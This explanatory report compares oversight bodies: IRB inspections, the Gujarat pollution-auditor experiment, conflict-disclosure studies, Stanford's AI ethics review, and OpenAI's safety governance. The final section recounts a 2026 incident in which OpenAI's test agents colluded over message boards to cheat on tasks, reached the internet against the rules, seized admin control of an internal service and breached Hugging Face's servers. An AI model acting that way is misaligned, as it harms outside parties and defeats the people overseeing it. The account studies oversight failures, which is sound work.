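GAO's 2023 report found that regulators rarely inspected boards of any kind. The FDA inspected about 13% of the organisations that run boards each year. OHRP completed about seven inspections a year, covering less than 1% of the organisations it oversees. It did not finish its first routine inspection of an independent board until 2022, when it found violations. Registration data were also unreliable. One organisation with eight boards had reported their combined number of studies as the figure for each board.

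Senator Warren's office (2023) responded that private-equity takeovers had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. GAO had not measured the possible effect on conflicts. It had reported this effect as a concern of the people it interviewed, who also praised private investment.

GAO had closed one of its four recommendations by December 2025. The FDA reviewed its inspections in 2024 and found that independent boards handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. That share was not low for their number, since they are only about 2% of all boards, but a bad decision by one of them can affect far more participants than one by a small hospital's board. The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. Doing the same for every board would take more than 300 inspections a year,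 about three times the current number.

OHRP is working on more accurate registration data and a better way to choose which boards to inspect, but it has told GAO that staff cuts are slowing both.

The recommendation that GAO closed was about measuring whether boards protect participants. GAO had suggested auditing board meetings and routinely sending boards mock proposals, as it had done undercover in 2009. OHRP and the FDA consulted an advisory committee and, in October 2024, held a public meeting on four possible approaches. They adopted no new measure, but GAO decided that these consultations met the intent of its recommendation.

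## Indian pollution auditors: an experiment on who chooses and pays the checker

Paid review boards may go easy on the clients who pay them, but GAO could not determine from its evidence whether they do. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a similar question in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed how auditors were chosen and paid at a randomly selected half of the factories in their sample, then compared the two halves.

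### The ordinary arrangement

Since 1996, the Gujarat High Court has required industrial plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney, and sent their report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

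The court had tried to keep auditors honest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore presumably not taking the readings at all.

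### The new arrangement

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them came under a new arrangement and 240 stayed under the old one.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees, which the plant pays | 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditor reports |
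| Re-checks | Very little oversight | An engineering college repeats a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings match the re-checks |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges had no clients among these plants, because their certificates covered a different class of factory. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

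Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants still under the old arrangement. Auditors did not know how likely a re-check was, and it did not affect their pay. The re-checks let the economists compare auditors' reports with another team's measurements under both arrangements.

### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor working under the old arrangement finds a plant's wastewater over the legal limit. He charges 24,000 rupees a year and could keep this client for two more years. If he reports the failure, the plant hires another auditor and he loses 48,000 rupees in fees. He may also lose other clients once they hear that he is strict. He can keep the work by writing down a figure just under the limit.

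A central pool now pays the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever he reports, and he is randomly assigned next year's plants. He therefore has no financial reason to hide a plant's failure unless the plant bribes him.

The auditor could still save money by not measuring. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to the plant and taking and analysing the samples costs about 26,000 rupees. Leaving aside his other costs, he keeps 45,000 if he invents the readings and 19,000 if he does the work. Pay for accuracy narrows the gap. An accurate auditor is paid 52,500 and keeps 26,500, while one who invents readings and lands in the bottom quarter keeps 35,000, which is still 8,500 more in a single year. But if the dishonest auditor also loses his place in the scheme, he is worse off by the second year, when he has kept 35,000 rupees in total and the honest auditor has kept 53,000.

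The experiment set no such penalty. Auditors may have expected one anyway, because the regulator could already strike them off.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that most plants met the limits when many did not. They reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for fine particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the re-checks. Ordinary measurement error would not bunch readings just below the limit. A plant that narrowly passes avoids a penalty and presumably attracts less suspicion than one that passes easily.

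The next table covers all the pollutants. The percentages are approximate, because they combine several of the paper's estimates.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Re-checks within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, which the economists treat as false reports | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new arrangement, in which somebody other than the plant chose and paid the auditors and might check their work. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new one. So the improvement did not come just from honest firms volunteering for the scheme.

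Auditors under the new arrangement still misreported some results. Their fine-particle readings fell just below the limit 39% of the time, compared with 14% for the re-checks. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, but the share was similar under both arrangements, and statistical corrections for the missing reports did not change the main finding.

Pollution was also lower under the new arrangement. When the economists surveyed both groups of plants about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the old group account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the economists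 capped the most extreme readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which makes it sound broader than it was.

The share of plants within the limits hardly rose, because the cuts in pollution came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it warned of closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave very dirty plants a much stronger reason to cut pollution than plants slightly over a limit.

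### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show which part of the new arrangement made auditors more honest, because the parts were all introduced together. There were too few plants to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some parts would work alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency, and re-checks alone would only weakly discourage leniency. Random assignment would not be enough if the fee did not cover the cost of the audit.

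Pay for accuracy is the only part of the new arrangement that started separately. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new arrangement jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump under the old one. But the economists had also just shown auditors how accurate they had been in the first year, so the feedback may have contributed. Re-checks alone may also have improved accuracy, though the evidence for this is weaker. After a college re-checked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm reported more accurately at the plants it audited under the old arrangement.

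The study is strong evidence that the whole package made auditors more honest in one industry over two years, but it does not prove that paying reviewers from a central pool would do so on its own. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

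Gujarat changed its rules in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie, which supported the study, adds in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that academic auditors re-check the work. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL mentions paying auditors for accuracy in the new scheme, or says how accurate the audits have been since.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since put random assignment into national rules for environmental auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not provide for random re-checks, and one clause still refers to audits that a plant itself assigns. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If the Gujarat economists are right that the parts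 of their reform depend on each other, random assignment without the other parts may achieve much less than the experiment did.

### Declaring a conflict

Few institutions change who chooses and pays their reviewers. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. People with a conflict must reveal it, so that those they advise can allow for the bias.

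Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. One group of students estimated how much money was in jars of coins, with advice from another group. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, 146 students took part, and advisers could handle each jar for as long as they liked. Estimators earned money for accuracy, while advisers with a conflict gained if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the conflict than when they could hide it, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration.

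Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure can make advice more biased. After disclosing, advisers may feel that they have already been fair and are free to exaggerate. They may also expect the other person to discount their figure, and so raise it in advance. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied both motives. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication of that paper, by Sunita Sah in 2019, as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, this time about house prices, but Sah found little or no effect on the estimates of the people they advised.

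*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) showed that disclosure can also help. An adviser knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the person being advised saw only a small corner and earned $5 for a guess within ten dots of the correct number. A conflicted adviser earned most if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. The adviser could not avoid this conflict in one experiment, but in another could turn it down and earn money only if the guess was accurate.

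| | Average exaggeration without disclosure | Average exaggeration with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser cannot refuse the conflict | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Adviser can refuse the conflict | 62 dots | 8 dots |

When advisers could refuse a conflict of interest, 63% accepted it if they could keep it secret and 33% if they had to disclose it. Most of those who refused gave an ethical reason. Another experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers found a similar pattern.

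Other laboratory experiments have had different results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe some in which disclosure worked better once advisers faced feedback, sanctions or damage to their reputation. They object that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own finding, but the objection is reasonable, because a biased reviewer is seldom obviously lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients.

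These were short games between strangers for a few dollars, and several of the studies come from the same small group of researchers. The most useful result for review committees is probably the difference between conflicts that people can refuse and those they cannot. A public register of payments might persuade a doctor on an IRB to stop consulting for a drug company. But she cannot stop being an employee of the university whose trial she is reviewing, and disclosing this to the board would not make her verdict less biased. A 2025 review of research on conflict-of-interest policy by S. Scott Graham and co-authors found that most of that research concerns disclosure by authors and that other remedies need evaluation.

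### Accountants who check their own work

Accountants' rules go further than disclosure and ban some combinations of work. One of the dangers described in the international ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) is the self-review threat, which arises when an accountant has to rely on earlier work by the same firm and may fail to judge it properly. For example, a firm might value a company's patents at $50 million and later audit the accounts that include that figure. If the auditors find the figure too high, they have to tell the client that their colleagues got it wrong.

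This is narrower than self-review by a university committee, whose members may not have worked on the project. It matters most where the same people help design something and later approve it, as when a member of an animal committee advises on a proposal and then votes for it.

The code used to ban particular services and let firms manage other threats with safeguards. In 2021 IESBA added a general ban on selling any service that creates a self-review threat to an audit client that is a "public interest entity", such as a listed company. The client's governing body, normally its board, must also agree to any other non-audit service. IESBA's staff compare the old and new wording in *Non-Assurance Services* (2021), and APESB (2021), the Australian body that adapts the code for local use, summarises the change. IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, notes that a service can create a self-review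 threat whatever the sum involved, so a firm could not defend the patent valuation by saying that it was small. India's 2025 rules similarly bar auditors from auditing a project whose environmental impact assessment they prepared.

American law restricts the same combination. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limits the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. It also set up a private non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted independence rules that focused on restricting these services and requiring their disclosure. Three former SEC chairmen had supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The audited company still pays the auditor.

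There is little evidence that such rules make audits more accurate. Congress changed several things at once in a law that covered public companies generally, so researchers have no randomly chosen group of companies that kept the old rules for comparison. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that research on incentives in audit markets had been mainly theoretical, and that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

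They did cite observational evidence from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. One study compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Another study found that, within a single agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex debts more accurately than the team closer to the business. Both findings suggest that commercial pressure affects judgement, although neither comes from a randomised experiment.

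### From emissions to the value of research

The Gujarat remedy depended on being able to measure the right answer. The law set a limit for each pollutant, and a second team could sample the same pipe a few days later. Reviewers of research have no equivalent way to check whether an experiment is worth doing. A second committee's verdict can't fill that role, because the animal committees that Plous and Herzog studied agreed so little. Paying committees to agree with a second committee would reward them for guessing what others think, and if nearly everyone approves nearly everything, they would be most likely to guess right by approving.

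The auditors also failed in a different way from the reviewers. Auditors in Gujarat hid bad readings or took no readings, whereas members of animal committees, even in Sweden, mostly do not raise the question of a project's purpose. Random assignment and a fixed fee could help a reviewer who doubts a project and keeps quiet for fear of losing a client, but would do little for one who assumes that the funder has already settled the question of purpose.

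The result applies better to questions of method. An outside veterinarian could visit a random fifth of laboratories without warning and check whether the animals got the promised pain relief, or whether the researcher used more animals than the committee approved. A regulator could then compare these findings with the institution's own inspection reports, as the economists did with the auditors' readings.

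A central pool and random assignment could also work where there is no measurable right answer. Drug companies could pay into a fund that assigns an IRB to each trial at random, so they could no longer shop for a lenient board. Some people propose similar rules for outside auditors of AI companies. But the Gujarat experiment tested random assignment only together with re-checks, so it gives little idea of how well random assignment would work alone. Each new board would also have to learn about the drug and the sponsor's earlier trials. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

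Honest reports also need somebody who will act on them. The plants that cut their pollution were the ones the regulator was most likely to shut down. A truthful reviewer has no such effect if the organisation can ignore the advice, as Axon could with its ethics board.

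## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: asking about purpose before the money is released

American animal committees usually see a project after a funder has backed it, and often take its value for granted. In 2020 Stanford University began reviewing some of its AI research earlier, through the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). The ESR applies to grants that the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) makes to researchers at the university. Applicants must describe the harm their work could do to society, and HAI releases the money only after a panel of professors has finished discussing that harm with them.

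Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) ran the review and reported on its first year in *ESR*. They built it because most AI research never goes to an IRB. A team that trains an algorithm may have no human subjects, and IRBs do not consider long-range effects on society even when they review a project.

### An AI tutor under review

In the review's first year, six professors of computer science, education and psychology proposed building AI tutors and testing them online and in schools. Like every applicant, they sent HAI a short statement of the risks with their grant proposal. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began asking what applicants would do about the risks.

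Researchers following the current instructions, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, explain three things about each risk: what could go wrong once the work leaves the laboratory, what principle researchers in the field should follow to prevent it, and how the project's design follows that principle. For example, an employer might use a sensing algorithm to spy on staff. The principle could be that the people being sensed should control the data, and the project could commit to running the algorithm only on the user's own device.

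HAI first judged the applications on merit and sent the panel only those it wanted to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from a different field. The panel included anthropologists, philosophers, doctors and computer scientists. Each reader wrote comments and scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the proposals with the highest scores and decided which applicants had to reply. Applicants saw the comments but not the scores or the readers' names, because the readers were their colleagues.

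The panel asked the tutoring team whether schools would use the system to replace teachers, and whether the training data would include students from different backgrounds. It also worried that a system trained to keep students enrolled might learn to focus on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poor.

The team cited research that teaching is among the jobs AI is least likely to displace, and promised to design the tutor for use with a teacher in the room. A member who specialised in education for marginalised communities would lead the work on representation, and the team would test the system with diverse groups. The team replied that one of the project's aims was already to prevent neglect of students at risk of dropping out, and that it would consult experts in educational equity throughout. The panel accepted these answers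 and recommended the grant.

An animal committee or an IRB would probably not have asked about teachers' jobs. But the panel responded to each concern by asking for a better design, and Bernstein and colleagues do not mention any discussion of whether the tutor was worth building. The panel seems to have considered new kinds of harm while still mostly asking about method.

### The first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (39% of the total), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

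Bernstein and colleagues counted the risks in the 35 seed proposals. The last column below covers only risks that the panel raised and the applicants had not.

| Risk | Proposals in which applicants named it | Proposals in which the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups missing from the data or from the intended users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
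| Affected people left out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others, such as governments | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society generally, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel added at least one risk to 26 of the 35 proposals. It approved 18 of these without requiring a reply, so the researchers were free to ignore the added risks. One team wanted to build models that interpret satellite and similar images for environmental work. The team acknowledged that authoritarian states could use the models for surveillance, but argued that such states already had the data to build their own. The panel objected that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, then approved the proposal without asking for a reply.

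Even when the panel did insist, it sometimes accepted little. Another team planned a device to detect stress at work, and at first promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team explained how it would protect its data, but not what would happen once somebody sold the device. The panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, although an employer who wanted to monitor anxious staff could ignore those papers.

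### What researchers said it changed

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said that the review had influenced their project's design. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which is wide because so few researchers answered. All the respondents said they would submit to the review again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed first time would do so only if they had to.

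Interviews with 16 grant holders suggested a more modest effect. Four named a specific part of their research that they had changed, including one who had changed the main research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to influence them later. Five saw no effect. The last said the panel's comments might have mattered if the project had not already collected the data in question.

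In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021), civil engineering professor Sarah Billington described her team's proposal for buildings that would sense how occupants were feeling and adjust to them. The panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor staff. The team then looked for new ways to anonymize the data and expanded its research to cover how people do and do not want others to use such data.

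This evidence is nearly all self-reported, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge its limitations. They had no record of researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the review. The survey left out the large grants, all of which the panel had sent back. The people who designed the review also evaluated it, though outside researchers did the interviews. One author, a dean who supervised some of the participants, stayed out of the data analysis. Comparing each research plan before and after the review would have given stronger evidence than asking researchers whether it had influenced them.

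The review has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024), in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US government funder of research, reported reviewing more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The letter did not report how often researchers had changed their plans or kept their promises, so these figures don't show whether the review works.

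It did describe one case in which the review led to further work. A team building an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised from the examples in the instructions that somebody could use it to find poisons. The team promised to monitor how people used the tool. The panel wanted more, so the team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. The team then went back to the panel voluntarily, and the organisers began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

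### Why the timing matters

Most AI researchers at Stanford don't need an IRB's approval, but many need funding, so tying the review to a grant gives the university some leverage. The review reaches researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion, and it does so while they can still change their plans. The interviewee who had already collected the data could no longer use the panel's advice.

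Review at publication happens only after the experiment, so a rejection can keep a paper out of a conference but can't prevent the research. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, and that year it accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026).

Funders review ordinary grant applications early enough to influence the research, but they rarely ask about harm. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funders such as the NSF ask applicants about the public benefit of their work, which gives applicants little reason to mention its dangers.

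Stanford's panel sees a proposal before HAI releases the money but after HAI has decided it would like to fund the project. HAI's choice could make the panel more likely to approve, as earlier funding may do with animal committees. The effect may be weaker at Stanford, because the researchers have spent nothing yet and may not know they were selected when the panel contacts them.

The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme used a similar order. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, ethics review usually followed the scientific evaluation and covered every proposal in line for funding. Independent outside experts did the ethics screening, whereas Stanford's panelists work at the same university as the applicants.

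In their letter to the NSF, the Stanford scholars suggested going further and making harm part of the merit review itself. The reviewers who score a proposal would consider its possible damage to society along with its benefits, with help from one or two extra members who knew the subject. This would come closer to asking about purpose, because the same people would judge both harms and benefits before anyone decided to fund the project. The scholars also thought it might take less time than setting up a separate panel.

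### Advice without a veto

The panel cannot refuse a project, only recommend that HAI not fund it. Bernstein and colleagues call that recommendation a last resort, and HAI kept the final decision. Margaret Levi, one of the review's founders, told Stanford HAI that decisions are "ultimately up to the individual researcher". Researchers who dislike the panel's advice can also look for money elsewhere, which Bernstein and colleagues cite in response to the worry that the review threatens academic freedom.

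No project failed the review in the first year, although at least one panel member wanted to veto several. The panel may have improved the weak proposals or been too lenient, and either could also explain animal committees' high approval rates.

It is unclear whether the review has stopped any projects since. According to Stanford HAI's 2024 letter, if no feasible safeguard is enough for the level of risk, the panel tells the researchers why it thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and informs the funder. That is a judgement about purpose, but the letter did not report how many projects had received it or whether HAI had ever withheld a grant. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists the panel's recommendation as one of the criteria for choosing projects, along with novelty and intellectual merit.

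Eleven of the 16 researchers interviewed agreed that the panel should have the power to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of them wanted it to work with the applicants first. Engineers were more hesitant, and some feared that worries about possible harm would stop people from studying important questions. A medical researcher pointed out that an IRB gets into trouble if it approves too many harmful experiments, and doubted that a panel with nothing at stake should decide which projects get money. This is a good argument against giving the current panel a veto, but holding the panel accountable for its decisions would address it.

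Another medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped the team decide whether the project's benefits outweighed its harms. In this case, the applicant wanted reviewers to consider the project's purpose.

Nobody has yet tested whether two Stanford panels would raise the same concerns about a proposal, the way Plous and Herzog tested animal committees. Bernstein and colleagues thought the general level of concern would be similar but wanted a study of the details. The panel also had no members from the communities the research might affect. Size is also a problem. David Magnus, another founder, said in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals was very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000.

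The founders hoped that other universities would copy the review. According to Stanford's Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub's *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* (2023), other Stanford programmes were exploring it, several large technology companies were using it as a model, and the European Commission's ethics service was among the outside bodies learning about it. The brochure did not name the companies or any other university. A company that funds its own research has no grants to withhold, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that it could tie a similar review to another resource, such as permission to hire staff.

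### Committees to protect AI systems

The Stanford panel considers what AI research might do to people. A few writers have proposed committees to consider what experiments might do to the AI systems themselves, in case some can be harmed. A 2019 essay in The Next Web called for oversight committees for research that might create conscious AI, with scrutiny like that given to animal experiments. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) lists IRBs among the models that offer both inspiration and warnings for institutions that would handle AI welfare. *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?* (2026), an essay on the Blog of the APA, asks whether a future AI system that convinced people it was sentient would deserve a review board, and concedes that the question sounds premature.

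The most detailed proposal is *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. Its author thinks current models probably have no interests that matter morally, but wants companies to try out procedures before any do. Reviewers would consider these questions:

- **Consent.** Should a model be able to opt out? The author rejects a general right to refuse, because a model that was secretly working against its developers could refuse the experiments most useful for safety.
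- **Deception.** When may researchers mislead a model? Banning all deception would defeat the point of many tests, but researchers could document the exceptions and tell the model the truth afterwards if that is cheap.
- **Monitoring.** Automated checks could look for signs of distress during an experiment and alert a person, who could then pause it.

The reviewers could be a regulator, outside consultants or a team inside the company. The author would not make their approval compulsory, partly to avoid slowing research and partly because binding rules would probably arrive too late. Companies would have a reason to hide anything that interfered with their experiments, so the author suggests that someone outside the experiment's team do the monitoring.

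Nearly all of this concerns method. A committee that tried to judge purpose would have to weigh an experiment's value against a harm that nobody knows how to measure and that may not exist, whereas animal committees can be fairly sure that a mouse feels pain.

None of these authors describes a committee already doing this work. The LessWrong author knew of nobody who monitored models' welfare during experiments. *Seeking feedback and collaborators for an AI welfare project*, a funding proposal by a public health physician, describes a panel of different AI models that would review safety tests for welfare concerns. The physician wrote that no process existed for reviewing such tests, although some would require consent or ethical review if done on people or animals.

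## OpenAI: internal safety review, a board committee and the Hugging Face incident

Stanford's panel can only advise the institute that awards the grants. OpenAI also has an internal advisory group, but a committee of its board can delay a model's release. In July 2026 the company's AI agents, models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a security test. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other companies and researchers. OpenAI and outside researchers later published accounts of what staff knew before the attack and what they decided to do about it.

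### Who approves what

OpenAI's main safety rules are in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the framework as the foundation.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of safety leaders from across OpenAI, recommends safeguards to top management. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. Like Axon's ethics board, it can only advise, although its members know far more about the work than Axon's board did.

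The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more power. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which until then could only make recommendations, would be able to supervise safety evaluations of new models and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with any concerns. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members in 2024 were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and now advises the US government on AI, joined the committee in September 2026.

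The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company board's meetings as an observer. The committee's other three members at the time also sat on the company's board. The Foundation announced that Christiano would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation also owns a significant stake in the company, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

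In 2025, three of the four people who could delay a launch were also directors of the company that wanted to launch. OpenAI has promised California's attorney general that it will put safety and security before financial considerations. The committee can cite this promise in an argument with management, but the promise does not stop its members from also serving as directors.

In his government job, Christiano will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models because of his new role. The government therefore loses an expert evaluator. The Foundation mentioned no limit in its announcement on what he may review for the committee.

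The framework requires safeguards before release for a model with High capabilities, but during development only for a model that reaches Critical. A research prototype that nobody plans to release therefore needs no safeguards under the framework unless somebody rates it Critical. The SSC's power to delay launches does not obviously cover a security test either, because a test is not a launch.

### The Preparedness team

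The SAG depends on others for the evidence it judges. The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report without first asking OpenAI for comment. On 18 August TNW added that a company spokesperson had told it, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

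The two accounts differ more about whether the team still exists than about who does its work. In both, separate senior people lead the work on biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that a third leader covers self-improving AI, and that all three report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to a narrower job on the implications of self-improving AI.

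TNW saw a benefit in the change, because risk analysts work better close to the engineers who understand the models. It also raised concerns that no single team now sees all the risks, and that people inside the teams that ship the product judge whether a model is dangerous. Jain's role partly addresses the second concern, because the three leaders report to the head of safety. But if the people who build a cyber model also help to assess it, the arrangement comes closer to the self-review that accountants' rules forbid.

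The SAG kept its formal role. OpenAI described it in late August as still overseeing the Preparedness Framework and making recommendations to the leadership.

### What staff knew and what they decided

ExploitGym, the test that led to the attack, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company called this routine testing and did not describe anyone reviewing the test's purpose beforehand.

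OpenAI says it runs such tests to choose the right safeguards before releasing a model. The model that did most of the damage, however, was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Testing it could still have been worthwhile, because a developer also needs to know when an unreleased model becomes dangerous, but nobody seems to have weighed that separate benefit against the risk.

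Part of the test may also have had little value. ExploitGym's creators have said some of its tasks may be impossible. When OpenAI checked, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). The agents had set up message boards to share ways of cheating, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An impossible task is a poor measure of a model's skill, so the runs most likely to cause trouble were probably also among the least informative. As with the Swiss animal experiments, a reviewer who examined the design beforehand would have had a better idea of the test's benefit.

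The table lists the decisions in OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | No halt; the activity continued in June |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and moving through the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
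| 5–6 July | Agents had gained administrator control of a shared software service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter limits |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | Resumed the cyber tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence that linked the agents to the breach | Stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |
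| 25 July | The prototype had driven most of the attack | Stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it |

The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July, more than six weeks after the sighting in May. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI got its next alert six days later.

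OpenAI did not say whom, if anyone, the internal team told in May. It wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the message board or what the agents' cooperation meant. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states more simply that OpenAI knew in late May. One team did know then, and some on-call staff knew by late June, but apparently nobody told the people who could have worked out what it meant.

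The missed warning in May mattered because the prototype kept training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes rewarded models for going outside the limits of a task. Stopping the runs in May might have prevented some of this behaviour, as well as the attack.

The judgement of 27 June is easier to defend. A security test is supposed to produce hacking, so an on-call responder could reasonably take signs of hacking as a test going to plan. Responders also correctly found that the alert was caused by agents that were meant to work alone but were cooperating and spreading through the network. Their mistake was probably to treat this explanation as a reason to carry on.

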